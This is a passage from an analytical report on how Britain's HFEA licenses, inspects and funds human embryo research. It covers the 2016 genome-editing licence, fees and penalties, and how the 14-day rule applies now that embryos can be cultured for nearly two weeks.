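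The lay majority partly addresses the distrust of experts that Warnock foresaw and Powell voiced. But lay members cannot easily judge whether an experiment will work, so they depend on the reviewers and on the staff who summarise the reviews. The minutes do not usually record individual votes, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the lay members ever disagree with the professionals.

If the HFEA intends to refuse a licence, the scientist can first put their case to the Licence Committee. If the refusal stands, the scientist can ask the Appeals Committee to reconsider it, and can then go to court, but only on a point of law. The HFEA's chair appoints the members of most of its committees, but that rule does not cover the Appeals Committee.

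When a licence is about to expire, the applicant goes through much of the process again. The Licence Committee applies the same tests to a renewal as to a new project and does not have to grant the renewal. However, if the committee's decision seems inconsistent with an earlier one, it has a stronger duty to explain why.

### The genome-editing licence of 2016

The renewal of one project at the Francis Crick Institute in London shows how the committee applies these tests. The project, first licensed in 2005, involved deriving stem cells from embryos and studying what keeps them able to form any tissue. Its Person Responsible, the developmental biologist Kathy Niakan, applied in September 2015 to renew the licence and add genome editing, according to Down To Earth's *The hottest technique in gene editing called CRISPR could soon be used*. The HFEA's *Genome editing* (2017) explains that the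 regulator had been able to license genome editing in embryos since October 2009 but had not yet done so.

Niakan's team had measured which genes are active in the individual cells of human embryos and found several that are not active in mouse embryos at the same stage. To learn what such a gene does, the team planned to disable it with CRISPR/Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA at a place set by a matching strand of RNA, and see how the embryo developed. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes a mistake that stops the gene from working. They would try the method first in stem cells and then in embryos, starting with the gene OCT4. Mouse embryos that lack OCT4 do not form the cells that become the body, but the team had evidence that the gene behaves differently in humans. The work would cover the first week of an embryo's growth, according to the Usher Institute's *Comment on HFEA’s decision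 to grant a licence for gene editing* (2016).

The published minutes and inspection report, HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), record that both outside reviewers had doubts. The first could not support the research. Both thought the team would need embryos at the one-cell stage or soon after, probably because an edit made later may reach only some of the cells. Clinics rarely have such early embryos to spare, and the first reviewer doubted there would be enough normal ones. The second asked whether the design used as few embryos as possible, whether enough would survive freezing and thawing, and whether the team had enough experience with the techniques. One reviewer also suggested blocking the genes' activity with RNA interference instead of cutting the DNA.

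According to the inspectors, the laboratory received 736 embryos over the three years of the previous licence and thawed 367, of which only 118 were good enough to use. (The inspectors also reported that the project used 149 embryos in 2014 alone, so the two counts must define use differently.) When fewer embryos survive thawing, a project needs more donations, which is one reason the inspectors had raised the matter with the clinic that supplied the embryos.

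Niakan answered the reviewers in detail. She divided the work into stages, estimated how many embryos each would need, and planned to begin each new stage only if the results of the previous one justified it. This reassured the committee. It accepted that a shortage of early embryos might make the research impractical, but did not think this should affect its licensing decision.

That part of the committee's reasoning is open to question. If the team could not get enough suitable embryos, it would learn nothing from the experiments, and the embryos it used would be wasted. The best defence is that the project was planned in stages, so if it failed early it would stop before using many embryos. But the decision then depends on the staged plan, which the committee did not make a condition of the licence.

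The committee's response to the reviewer's suggestion of RNA interference is more convincing. The committee thought CRISPR/Cas9 more efficient and more precise, and RNA interference would also have needed human embryos, so the suggestion gave no reason to think that the scientists could do without them. The committee also took the suggestion as a sign that the reviewer supported studying genes in human embryos, which is a generous reading of a critical review.

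The committee found that the project served three of the purposes allowed by law: treating serious disease, understanding how embryos develop and, newly added, treating infertility. It found the use of embryos necessary because the genes of interest are not active in mouse embryos at the same stage, human development differs from that of other animals in several ways, and stem cells cannot reproduce everything that happens in an embryo.

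Two problems remained. The new experiments would use an incubator in a room shared with other research groups, and the incubator did not yet have a lock. Niakan promised not to use it until it did, and the inspectors decided that they need not make a formal recommendation. The more serious problem was ethics approval. The ethics committee that had approved the original project had not approved the genome editing, and had told Niakan to wait until the HFEA granted a licence. But the HFEA requires ethics approval with the application, so each body was in effect waiting for the other. The inspectors recorded the missing approval as a major failure to comply, although Niakan had tried to get it. After several discussions, the committee agreed to consider her request.

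The HFEA's legal adviser said that the committee could either adjourn or grant the licence with a condition. On 14 January 2016, the committee, whose four members included a bishop, renewed the licence for three years on condition that none of the new research began until the HFEA had seen proof of ethics approval. The members also asked to see the project's annual reports and any future applications themselves, rather than have staff handle them as routine business.

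| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | Niakan applies to renew the licence and add genome editing |
| 20 October 2015 | Two inspectors visit the laboratory |
| 11 December 2015 | The ethics committee receives her request to cover the new work |
| 14 January 2016 | The Licence Committee renews the licence for three years, with a condition |
| 28 January 2016 | The chair signs the minutes |
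| 1 February 2016 | The HFEA announces the decision |

The decision took about four months, in line with the HFEA's present target. The laboratory already held a licence and had two clinics supplying it with embryos, which a new team would have needed time to arrange before it could apply.

The announcement revived fears of "designer babies", as Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016) reported. The committee did not have to weigh these fears. Transferring a research embryo to a woman is a crime, as the HFEA pointed out when it announced the licence, and the legal tests do not cover where a line of research might lead. Someone who objects to genome editing because of what future parents or governments might do with it would have to persuade Parliament to ban it. These narrow tests make the committee's task manageable, but they leave no one who decides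 on a licence responsible for considering the direction of the field as a whole.

The project has since moved to the University of Cambridge, where it is the one project with licences for two buildings. The Licence Committee renewed both licences for three years in May 2026.

### Questions and adjournments in 2026

The committee's meeting on 7 May 2026 was unusual because every item concerned research. Graham James, who still chaired the committee, told the rest of the HFEA that it had earlier adjourned two of the cases to ask for more information.

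| Project | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh Fertility Preservation | New licence, previously adjourned | Approved for one year |
| Francis Crick Institute (a different project from Niakan's) | New licence | Approved for one year |
| Newcastle Fertility Centre | Renewal | Approved for three years |
| University of Cambridge, first building | Renewal | Approved for three years |
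| University of Cambridge, second building | Renewal | Approved for three years |
| Human Embryo Research Centre | Change to activities and purposes, previously adjourned | Approved |

James described how closely members read the papers and mentioned the number of eggs and embryos that some projects require. HFEA minutes do not connect that remark with the two adjourned cases, but they show that the committee was prepared to delay a decision when it was not satisfied.

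Every project on the list succeeded, which may be because the committee approves whatever it receives or because weak applications drop out earlier. An applicant has to get past the HFEA's staff, an ethics committee, outside reviewers and inspectors before the committee meets, and members who still have doubts can adjourn the case and let the scientist improve it. The results alone cannot settle which explanation is right. The 2016 minutes support the second, since the reviewers made serious criticisms that Niakan had to answer, but the minutes also show that the committee granted the licence although one of its two reviewers had declined to support it.

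Both new projects received one-year licences, while the established ones received three-year licences. The committee had earlier given Newcastle scientists one year for their first cloning project, three months after they announced their application, according to The Scientist's *UK grants cloning license*. A short licence lets the committee see what a team does with its first embryos before granting a longer one. But a scientist who allows four months for the renewal must apply again after only eight months of work.

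### Complaints about delay and cost

The longest delays have come when the HFEA was unsure what the law allowed. In the 2000s, scientists in Newcastle and London asked to create embryos that combined human DNA with animal eggs. The HFEA held a public consultation before deciding. Lyle Armstrong, a Newcastle applicant, told The Scientist's *UK delays hybrid embryo decision* that the delay was "a bit disappointing" but would give his team a chance to explain its work to the public. The HFEA's Angela McNab said that the law at the time did not prohibit the research and that it might fall within the regulator's remit. The HFEA then deliberated for twelve months, according to BioNews' *HFEA authorises research using human-animal hybrid embryos*. BioCentury's *HFEA grants licenses to use hybrid embryos in research* (2008) reported that it granted the two one-year licences in January 2008.

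A year is a long wait for a researcher whose grant may last only three years. But the HFEA had no precedent to follow, and a hurried decision on a contentious subject could have damaged public trust in the rest of embryo research. Ordinary applications move faster. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, told its members in May 2026 that it had issued every licence on time in the year to March. His figure covers clinics as well as laboratories, and clinics hold most of the licences, so we can infer little from it about how long research applicants wait. It also excludes the months they may spend on ethics approval and finding donors.

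The sharpest dispute was about fees. In the mid-2000s the HFEA charged £200 to process a research licence and proposed three options for raising the fee steeply, one of them to £6,000. It argued that "researchers must bear a more realistic licence fee" to cover the cost of regulating them, according to BioEdge's *Steep fee rises mooted for embryo research in UK*.

Scientists objected that the fee would destroy research in fields where Britain was strong. Neil McClure, a professor at Queen's University Belfast, also questioned why the HFEA regulated so much of this research. He told a parliamentary committee that the regulator should leave "basic projects" on IVF and stem cells alone and concentrate on controversial work, such as cloning or genetic modification. Simon Festing, of the Association of Medical Research Charities, complained about bureaucracy as well as cost. The HFEA abandoned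 the plan, to researchers' great relief, Nordling reported in *UK scraps embryo fee hike*.

McClure's distinction has some merit, because an experiment that repeats a familiar method on surplus embryos raises fewer questions than one that edits their genes. The HFEA now makes a similar distinction when it sends routine renewals to its staff and keeps difficult cases for the Licence Committee. But it cannot exempt simpler projects altogether, because Parliament's compromise with opponents of research was that the regulator would examine every use of an embryo, and the necessity test protects embryos in routine experiments as much as in novel ones.

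The regulator's argument about costs was also reasonable, since two expert reviews, a two-person inspection and a committee meeting with a lawyer present must cost far more than £750. But even at the higher rate, research fees would have made little difference to the HFEA's budget. If each of the 18 projects running in late 2025 paid £6,000 every three years, the HFEA would collect £36,000 a year, compared with £4,500 at the present top rate of £750. Its deficit in 2025/26 was £299,000.

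Fees from the fertility sector provide about 95 per cent of the HFEA's funding. Each chargeable IVF treatment now brings in £115, so seven treatments raise more than a research licence does. Many clinics pass this charge on to patients, who are in effect paying to regulate scientists. Patients have also gained from the research, but those paying today may not benefit from today's experiments. The HFEA has promised a full review of its fees in 2026/27, which could reopen the question of who should pay for regulating research.

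## Inspection, records and penalties

The HFEA learns what happens to embryos in a licensed laboratory from visits, written records and a yearly return. An experiment on an embryo lasts at most 14 days, and an inspector may visit only once in 18 months, so inspectors see very few of the embryos. They mostly check documents, and so rely heavily on the laboratory to keep full and honest records.

### How often inspectors come

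The 1990 Act requires an on-site inspection of licensed clinics every two years, according to the HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2021/2022*. A treatment licence can last four years, so a clinic has a full inspection when its licence comes up for renewal and a narrower interim one in between. Research licences last three years at most, and laboratories have the same two kinds of inspection on a shorter cycle. The page for one laboratory, the HFEA's *Human Embryo Research Centre*, lists these reports since the middle of 2022:

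| Date | Type of inspection report |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2022 | Renewal |
| 13 May 2024 | Interim |
| 7 March 2025 | Change of premises |
| 7 May 2025 | Variation of premises |
| 11 August 2025 | Renewal |
| 3 February 2026 | Other |
| 22 May 2026 | Progress report |

The interim report came 22 months after the first renewal, and the second renewal came 15 months after that report. The change of premises led to two more reports in the spring of 2025. The last report is dated two weeks after the Licence Committee approved a request it had earlier adjourned, which allowed the centre to add to its activities and research purposes. On this evidence, a laboratory that changes nothing can expect an inspection about every year and a half, and one that moves or expands its project can expect more frequent contact with the HFEA.

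Since the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors have combined remote assessment with visits, and the government's internal auditors gave this approach their highest rating, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023). Some clinics complained that inspectors checked the same things twice, once remotely and again in person.

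The HFEA usually carries out interim inspections of clinics without warning or at short notice, and it told clinics that this would continue in 2026 so that inspectors could see them operating normally. A surprise visit would be especially useful in an embryo laboratory. If an embryo is growing in the incubator, the inspector can read its label, look up when the clinic mixed the eggs and sperm, and count the days. A week later the embryo will probably be gone, and the inspector will have to rely on the laboratory's account of when it was removed.

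The HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022) for research allow any HFEA member or employee who shows identification to enter the premises "at all reasonable times", examine the equipment and records, and watch any activity. The laboratory must answer written requests for information within 28 days. The Person Responsible must ensure that staff co-operate fully with the HFEA and any law enforcement agency that investigates.

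### Following one embryo through the records

Section 15 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* leaves the HFEA to specify what a laboratory's records must contain. The licence conditions add duties at each stage. In the earlier example, a clinic creates an embryo on 2 March 2026 and freezes it five days later. The couple finish their treatment and decide to donate it to a research project. The woman signs the consent form on 1 June and her partner on 10 June.

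The laboratory must record the date of consent, a duty that also appears in the HFEA's *Recording and providing information* (2022). An embryo may stay in storage for research for no more than ten years from that date. When two people consent on different days, the later day counts, so this embryo could remain in the freezer until 9 June 2036. If nobody has used it by then, the laboratory must remove and dispose of it.

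Each embryo needs a unique label so that the laboratory can identify it if the couple withdraw consent, which they can do until researchers use it. The label also ties the embryo to one project. For example, a scientist with embryos left over from a study of miscarriage may not use them for a study of contraception.

When the laboratory thaws the embryo on 7 September, the 14-day count resumes. The licence requires written procedures to ensure that no embryo develops past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak. The laboratory designs these procedures, but any workable one needs the dates of fertilisation, freezing, thawing and the end of the experiment. An inspector can use those dates to quickly calculate how long the embryo developed. The streak is harder to check from records, because only someone who looked at the embryo in time could know whether one had formed early.

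Scientists who derive a line of stem cells from an embryo must deposit a sample in the UK Stem Cell Bank. The line can keep growing for decades after the embryo is gone, and the donors have no control over it. If the cells are meant for treating patients, the laboratory must meet many more conditions, including an independent audit at least every two years.

Laboratories may not remove information from these records until a period set by the HFEA has passed. Staff must follow written procedures to keep clinical and research roles separate, so that the person treating a patient has no stake in how many embryos she donates.

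### The annual return

Each January, laboratories report the total number of embryos they created, used or disposed of in the previous year. They submit the return on a standard electronic form. The return for 2025 was due by 31 January 2026, and the Person Responsible had to confirm that it was true and accurate (HFEA, 2025).

The regulator can check the totals against each other. The embryos a laboratory has received and created should equal those it has used, disposed of and still has in the freezer, and the number received should match what its partner clinics sent. A gap would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. But the totals do not show how long any embryo lived, and the word "used" can cause confusion, as the conflicting counts for Kathy Niakan's genome-editing project showed.

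The return is a count, so the HFEA learns little from it about whether the science is going well. The Licence Committee considers that question when the licence expires and it reviews the project. A team with a three-year licence could therefore spend most of that time on an experiment that was not working, unless inspectors noticed the problem at an interim inspection or the committee had asked for yearly reports, as it did with Niakan's project.

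### What happens when inspectors find a fault

Inspectors grade failures to comply with the rules. A "critical" failure poses a significant risk of harm to a patient, a donor, an embryo or a future child. A "major" failure poses an indirect risk of that kind or seriously departs from the law, and lesser failures are graded "other". Inspectors normally attach a recommendation to each failure, setting out what the Person Responsible must do and by when. Across the whole fertility sector, the HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) reports 88 inspections and 131 failures to comply in the year to March 2025.

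The inspection of Niakan's laboratory in October 2015 shows how flexible the system is. A promise was enough to settle the problem of the unlocked incubator, while the major failure, the missing ethics approval, led to a licence condition. The condition held up the new experiments until the approval arrived. This was probably better than setting a deadline, because a laboratory that misses a deadline may keep working while it argues about the delay. Having to wait for approval also gives a laboratory a strong reason to get it quickly.

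The HFEA can also act without closing a laboratory. It can inspect again, and in 2025/26 it made 11 extra inspections of licensed centres because of whistleblowing, complaints or its own concerns, according to HFEA papers from July 2026. It can grant a licence for one year instead of three. It can also change a licence's terms without waiting for the holder to apply, as it did for two clinics after interim inspections in May 2026.

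Suspending a licence stops the work at once. Under the Act, the HFEA can do this when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that it could revoke the licence, so it does not have to finish an investigation first. The HFEA suspended the licence of Homerton Fertility Centre, a London treatment clinic, for five months in 2024, according to its minutes. The effect on a research laboratory could be worse in one respect, since an embryo already growing in an incubator cannot be kept until an appeal is decided.

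The HFEA can revoke a licence on grounds that include false or misleading information in the application, unsuitable premises, and a Person Responsible who fails in their duties. According to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026), the holder can challenge a proposal to revoke before a committee of seven people who are not HFEA members, and then before an Appeals Committee of seven other non-members. An appeal against a suspension goes straight to the Appeals Committee, which makes sense because the holder's work has already stopped.

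### Crimes and prosecutions

Section 41 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* reserves its heaviest penalty for acts that no licence could have permitted. Anyone who keeps an embryo beyond the 14-day limit can be imprisoned for up to ten years, fined, or both. The maximum prison term is two years for keeping or using an embryo without a licence in a way that a licence could have allowed, and for knowingly or recklessly giving false information to obtain one.

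So a scientist who studies an embryo for five days without ever applying for a licence risks two years in prison, while a licensed scientist who keeps one for 15 days risks ten. The licensed scientist faces the longer sentence, even though the other avoided the whole system, because in the bargain Parliament made in 1990 it promised the public a limit and used licensing to keep that promise.

The HFEA cannot prosecute anyone on its own. In England and Wales, a prosecution under the Act needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the national prosecution service. A licensed scientist has a defence if they took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence to avoid the offence. A laboratory's written procedures for the 14-day limit may therefore matter in court as well as to inspectors. A researcher whose colleague misread a label, for example, would want to show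 that the laboratory had a sensible system and that everyone normally followed it.

Britain seems never to have prosecuted anyone over embryo research, either for working without a licence or for breaching the 14-day rule. This fits the view that scientists obey the law. Each laboratory has a named person with a lot to lose, and colleagues who shared the incubator would know about a breach.

It is much weaker evidence that the system would catch someone who did not obey. For most of the time the Act has been in force, nobody could keep a human embryo alive for close to 14 days, so nobody could have broken the limit. The HFEA also has milder remedies than a criminal trial and would normally try them first, so breaches of other rules could occur without reaching a court. And if a researcher kept an embryo for two extra days and wrote down the wrong date, the records would appear to comply.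 An inspector could not discover the lie by counting the days in the file, but might do so through a witness, a photograph or a surprise visit.

The need to publish probably protects the 14-day limit more than the threat of prison does, because any reader of a paper on a 16-day embryo could see that the researchers had committed a crime. The same need made cheating hard to hide under voluntary licensing. A company that wanted the knowledge for its own products would have less need to publish, and the regime has had little experience with such laboratories.

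### The size and cost of the regulator

Embryo research is a small part of what the HFEA does. Set against the 18 research projects running in late 2025 are more than a hundred fertility clinics, along with the national register of treatments and donors. In the year to March 2025, 34 of the 141 licensed centres held licences for research or storage rather than treatment. The 2025/26 accounts use a slightly different count:

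| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Active clinics and research establishments | 139 | 136 |
| Inspections | 88 | 92 |
| Licence renewals considered | 24 | 50 |
| Average working days from inspection to decision | 54 | 60 |
| Staff | 86 | 88 |
| Operating income | £7.0 million | £6.8 million |
| Government grant for running costs and projects | £410,000 | £1.135 million |

Visiting every centre once every two years would take about 68 inspections a year, so the 92 inspections in 2025/26 left some room for extra visits and changes of premises. The number of renewals doubled, and decisions took slightly longer but were still well within the target of 80 working days.

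Nobody publishes a reliable figure for how many embryos British laboratories now use each year. The best guide is an estimate that 675 were donated in 2019. At that scale, a single inspector could read the file on every embryo.

Fees and bank interest provided about 85 per cent of the HFEA's income in 2025/26, down from the usual 95 per cent or so, because the government gave about £740,000 towards replacing old computer systems. These included the database that holds inspection and licensing records, which the HFEA described as obsolete and at risk of failure.

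The HFEA still ran a pre-audit deficit of £299,000 because clinics carried out fewer fertility treatments than expected, while software licences and staff cost more. It put off some spending, delayed recruitment and asked the Department of Health and Social Care to cover the shortfall. Any new scheme from its fee review will need approval from the Treasury and the department.

The inspection of embryo research laboratories depends on fees from IVF treatment, so a year with fewer patients leaves less money for regulating research, even though the work is no easier. This funding also gives the HFEA a small financial reason not to suspend a busy clinic, since a suspended clinic pays no treatment fees. Its suspension of the Homerton clinic suggests that it can resist this incentive.

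### What the independent review found

In 2023 the department published a review of the HFEA led by Roland Green, an outsider, with a team of officials separate from those who make fertility policy. Its main recommendation was that the HFEA remain an executive non-departmental public body. As such, the HFEA is partly funded by ministers, who also appoint its members, but it runs its own affairs and makes its own licensing decisions.

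Green's team considered merging the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority with other health regulators. Several of these also issue licences and carry out inspections, including the Human Tissue Authority, which oversees the storage and use of human tissue. The team concluded that a merger would save little and might reduce public confidence in the regulation of such a sensitive field. The second reason is stronger. The members of a regulator that deals only with eggs, sperm and embryos have chosen to think about them, and its decisions attract attention that they would not get inside a large agency for hospitals.

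The review was less satisfied with the HFEA's powers. It supported a focus on clinics that perform badly, but found that current law limits how far inspections can be based on risk. Ministers could change some of the inspection rules by secondary legislation, but some of the stronger powers the HFEA has requested to enforce licences would need a new Act. The HFEA has few options between asking a centre to improve and stopping its work, which is awkward when the fault is serious but patients are in the middle of treatment.

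The reviewers called the department's oversight of the HFEA effective but noted that only a few officials carry it out. These officials rely heavily on the HFEA for their knowledge of the field, so they might not notice an error that the HFEA had missed. The reviewers also had a limited view of the HFEA's internal workings. They did not concentrate on governance because they judged the arrangements good, and they had the HFEA's self-assessment when they made that choice. Their only site visit was to a fertility clinic.

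The Progress Educational Trust (2023), the charity that publishes BioNews, complained that the HFEA's consultation on reforming the law had discussed inspection only for treatment centres, as though research were "an afterthought". It also worried that, under a more flexible inspection timetable, a clinic that had criticised the HFEA or taken it to court might see frequent visits as persecution, so it wanted the regulator to explain clearly how it chose whom to inspect.

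That concern would apply to laboratories, but the HFEA could apply a fairly objective test based on how close a team's experiments come to the 14-day limit. A team that works up to day 13 has only hours to spare, so it is more likely to breach the limit by accident than one that stops every experiment at day six. The HFEA could easily justify visiting the first team more often, even to a scientist who had quarrelled with it.

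## Keeping to the limit once embryos could be grown for almost two weeks

For the first 26 years of the 1990 Act, the 14-day rule did not restrict experiments in practice, because no human embryo survived nearly that long in a laboratory. By 1984 the longest-lived had reached five or six days. Standard methods hardly improved after that, and the 2020 review *Mechanisms of human embryo development* puts their limit at day six or seven. But in May 2016 two laboratories, one in Cambridge and one in New York, reported keeping embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. From then on, some researchers had to stop experiments they might have been able to continue in order to obey the rule.

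### Getting an embryo past the first week

Around the end of its first week, an embryo in the body burrows into the lining of the uterus. In an ordinary dish it has nothing to burrow into, and it soon dies. Some researchers had tried growing human embryos on a layer of cells taken from the uterine lining, but nobody knew how closely these embryos resembled normal ones, according to Morris (2017), in *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days*. Morris is a sympathetic source, having worked in the Cambridge laboratory of Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, where the successful method began.

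The Cambridge group started with mice. It wanted to watch how a mouse embryo acquires a front and a back, which happens out of sight while the embryo is implanting. Scientists had tried to culture embryos through this stage in the 1970s, with limited success. In 2012 the group published a method that relied on serum from human umbilical cords, added to the liquid in which the embryos grew, and a gel of suitable stiffness, coated with collagen and other proteins, to which they could attach. About 80 per cent of the embryos attached, and around half of those formed the cup-shaped structure that a mouse embryo has at this stage.

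Serum varies from one batch to the next, which makes experiments hard to repeat, so the group devised a second liquid for embryos that had attached. It contained the hormones oestradiol and progesterone and a manufactured substitute for serum. The group also replaced the gel with plastic suited to microscopes so that researchers could film the embryos as they grew. Later experiments showed that mouse embryos could develop while floating in a drop of liquid. A mouse embryo at this stage evidently doesn't need signals from the uterus to organise itself.

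### The two studies of 2016

When the Cambridge group moved on to human embryos, it taught the method to Alessia Deglincerti, who worked in Ali Brivanlou's laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York, so that a second team could check the results. The two teams published at the same time. The Cambridge paper is Shahbazi, Jedrusik and colleagues (2016), *Self-organisation of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues*. Kathy Niakan, who had won her genome-editing licence that January, is a co-author. The New York paper is Deglincerti, Croft and colleagues (2016), *Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo*. Zernicka-Goetz is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent, but the method did work for both teams.

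Both teams used the two liquids developed for mice, and the embryos attached to the dish by about the end of the first week. Over the next few days, the cells that would have become the body formed a flat disc of two layers, whereas the same cells in a mouse form a cup. A cavity that would have become the amniotic sac opened, a yolk sac began to form, and the outer cells began turning into placental cell types. Brivanlou's team had expected an embryo to need chemical signals from the mother's tissue. Brivanlou told Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development* that development had "occurred normally" without them for at least the first 12 days.

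The word "normally" was generous, because only a small minority of the embryos got that far. Those embryos contained most of the expected types of cell, but HFEA staff noted in a November 2024 paper for the authority's members that some types clustered differently from those in the body. Abnormal cells and the absence of a uterus may have been among the causes. The two teams had shown that a human embryo can develop a long way on its own, but not that an embryo in a dish is a reliable guide to one in a pregnancy.

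The survival rate rose to 23.4 per cent in 2020, when a Chinese team led by Tianqing Li grew embryos in three dimensions so that they did not flatten against plastic. *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems*, a review published in January 2026, describes the procedure. The team added lactate and pyruvate, which embryos use as fuel, and a chemical that stops cells from dying under stress. It kept each embryo in its own small well, embedded it on day nine in a dilute protein gel, and changed half the liquid every day.

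Both of the 2016 teams stopped because of the 14-day rule, but accounts differ on how close they came to the limit. Morris's title refers to 14 days, while her text says that the teams stopped before 14 days. Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, says that scientists had kept embryos alive "up to this legal threshold". The accounts probably differ because there are two ways of numbering days. Embryologists' day 13 is the fourteenth day of the legal period, so a British team that stopped on day 13 had used the whole period.

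### Monkey embryos past day 20

The best evidence of what might happen to a human embryo grown in a laboratory past 14 days comes from monkeys. In 2019 two teams working in China reported growing embryos of the cynomolgus monkey, a macaque, to day 20. In 2023 others reached day 25, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics now puts the record at about 27 days. The monkey embryos formed a primitive streak and the precursors of eggs and sperm, and the tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord began to fold.

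*Pluripotent stem cells for the study of early human embryology*, a 2021 review, reports that scientists have grown mouse, monkey and human embryos in the same two liquids. HFEA staff thought it "reasonable to assume" that similar conditions could keep human embryos alive for longer than 14 days.

The Nuffield Council is more cautious. Monkey and human embryos develop and implant differently, and nobody yet has a reliable, efficient method even for monkeys, partly because the embryo and its supporting tissues must both thrive. The Progress Educational Trust reported in 2016 that later embryos also need a mixture of the mother's hormones and nutrients that nobody had identified. Still later, a laboratory would need a substitute for the placenta and umbilical cord. Overall, the evidence suggests that a few human embryos would probably live past day 14 if researchers let them, but there is little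 reason to expect many to reach day 28.

### Whether anyone has passed day 14

No group appears to have reported growing a human embryo past day 14. A PoliticsHome article claimed that "it has become possible to culture human embryos beyond the 14-day limit", and HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record a staff member saying something similar. But the paper prepared for that meeting acknowledged that nobody had yet done it. The claim seems to be an inference from the monkey studies that people have repeated as if it were an experimental result.

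The Nuffield Council's search also found no such experiment, but its reviewers examined only a sample of the international literature since 2017 and described their coverage as less complete than for Britain. They could have missed an obscure paper, though a paper on a 16-day human embryo would probably have drawn attention, since the 2016 studies made news around the world and readers of *Science* voted them the breakthrough of the year. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, a web page updated in December 2026, still says only that scientific advances "may make it possible" to keep embryos for longer.

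The Chinese embryos of 2020 came closest to the limit in their stage of development, and specialists have described them as being on either side of the point at which a British researcher would have to stop. The 2020 review describes them as developing "up to the gastrula stage", which would mean that they had begun to form the three layers that follow the primitive streak. The team that grew them reported only the first rudiment of a streak, and the title of its paper calls the embryos "pre-gastrulation".

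Much of the important recent work stops well short of the limit. In 2026 a Cambridge team reported in *Nature* that it had disabled a gene called NANOG in human embryos, using a form of gene editing that changes a single letter of DNA. Without the gene, the embryos did not form the cells that give rise to the body, but the supporting tissues developed much as usual. In mice, losing NANOG damages both kinds of tissue. According to RMF24's *Odkryto gen kluczowy dla rozwoju ludzkiego embrionu*, a Polish news report, the team grew the embryos for at most six and a half days and then destroyed them.

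### Slow embryos, fast embryos and the streak

The limit in the 1990 Act has two parts, the appearance of the primitive streak and the count of 14 days. How they fitted together hardly mattered while no embryo came near either. The next table applies the limit to three imaginary embryos that develop at different speeds, using embryologists' days. The last column shows when research on each would have to stop if the streak were the only limit.

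| Embryo | Streak would appear on | Must stop under the 1990 Act | Must stop if only the streak counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Day 12 | Day 12 | Day 12 |
| Typical | Day 15 | Day 13 | Day 15 |
| Slow | Day 18 | Day 13 | Day 18 |

The primitive streak matters in Britain only if an embryo develops at least two days ahead of schedule. Embryos grown in a dish seem more likely to develop late. Morris mentions that even mouse embryos can lag when they attach, and that surgical techniques, such as removing part of the outer layer beforehand, reduce the delay. In practice, the 14-day count therefore nearly always sets the limit.

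The streak would also be hard to rely on. It is a faint line of cells in a disc far smaller than a pinhead, and it may be hidden or misshapen in an embryo that has flattened onto plastic. Biologists usually confirm that it has begun to form by staining for proteins such as Brachyury, which the cells make at that point, but staining kills the embryo. Mouse researchers can avoid this by breeding animals whose cells glow when a chosen gene is active, but donated human embryos carry no such label. A laboratory might therefore learn that an embryo had formed a streak only after ending the experiment.

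If a British team stained a day-12 embryo and found a few cells making Brachyury, a protein found in the primitive streak, it would be unclear whether the streak had "appeared", because the Act doesn't define the word and no court has had to. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the researchers had kept the embryo after the streak appeared when they could not have seen it, and the researchers could reply that they had taken all reasonable steps. They could avoid the question by stopping on day 11.

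Abnormal embryos make a developmental limit even harder to apply. Of the 121 British studies of donated embryos that the Nuffield Council's reviewers examined, ten reported using embryos that had stopped developing, were abnormal, or were unfit for transfer or freezing. Such an embryo may never form a streak, and one part of it may develop while another dies, so it has no single stage. In *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) describe a common broad reading of the rule, under which research must stop at 14 days or at the stage that a 14-day-old embryo normally reaches. That reading is useful for embryo models, which have no date of fertilisation, but someone would have to decide what stage a disordered embryo had reached.

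Some international guidance has nevertheless moved towards using the streak as the limit. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, a 2024 article, updated guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, forbade growing embryos beyond the streak stage, however many days they had spent in a dish. That rule would have allowed researchers to grow a slowly developing embryo for several more days.

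The Warnock Committee set the limit in days rather than by stage of development to avoid such disputes, and the difficulty of judging an embryo's stage in a dish supports that choice.

### The margin that laboratories leave

A laboratory that wants to use the full period has to plan exactly when each experiment will end. The HFEA expects a licence application to set out clear experimental endpoints, and the records must let an auditor confirm that the team kept to them. Researchers usually end an experiment by fixing the embryo, which means killing it with a chemical that preserves its structure. They can then slice, stain and photograph it for months after the deadline, because the limit applies only while the embryo is alive.

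The end date of an experiment can depend more on the days of the week than on the science. An embryo fertilised on a Monday reaches its last lawful day on a Sunday, so if nobody works at weekends, the experiment has to end on the Friday, which is day 11. For embryos that have been frozen, it is also uncertain how to count parts of days, and a laboratory that counts cautiously will finish on day 12. A careful laboratory therefore gets 12 or 13 days out of the legal 14.

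Researchers have even less time for experiments on donated embryos. Clinics often freeze embryos on day five or six, so a laboratory that thaws one has about a week to work with it, and the embryo may spend the first day or two recovering and attaching. Each day the laboratory leaves as a safety margin before the limit takes up a substantial part of the remaining time.

### Whether the rule discourages work on days 10 to 13

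The rule might discourage legal research if the last few days before the limit are awkward to use. A team has to spend months learning to grow embryos to day 13, but the events most worth studying, the formation of the primitive streak and the first organs, happen just after the limit. Scientists could also go to prison for miscounting the days, so they might reasonably decide to study something else.

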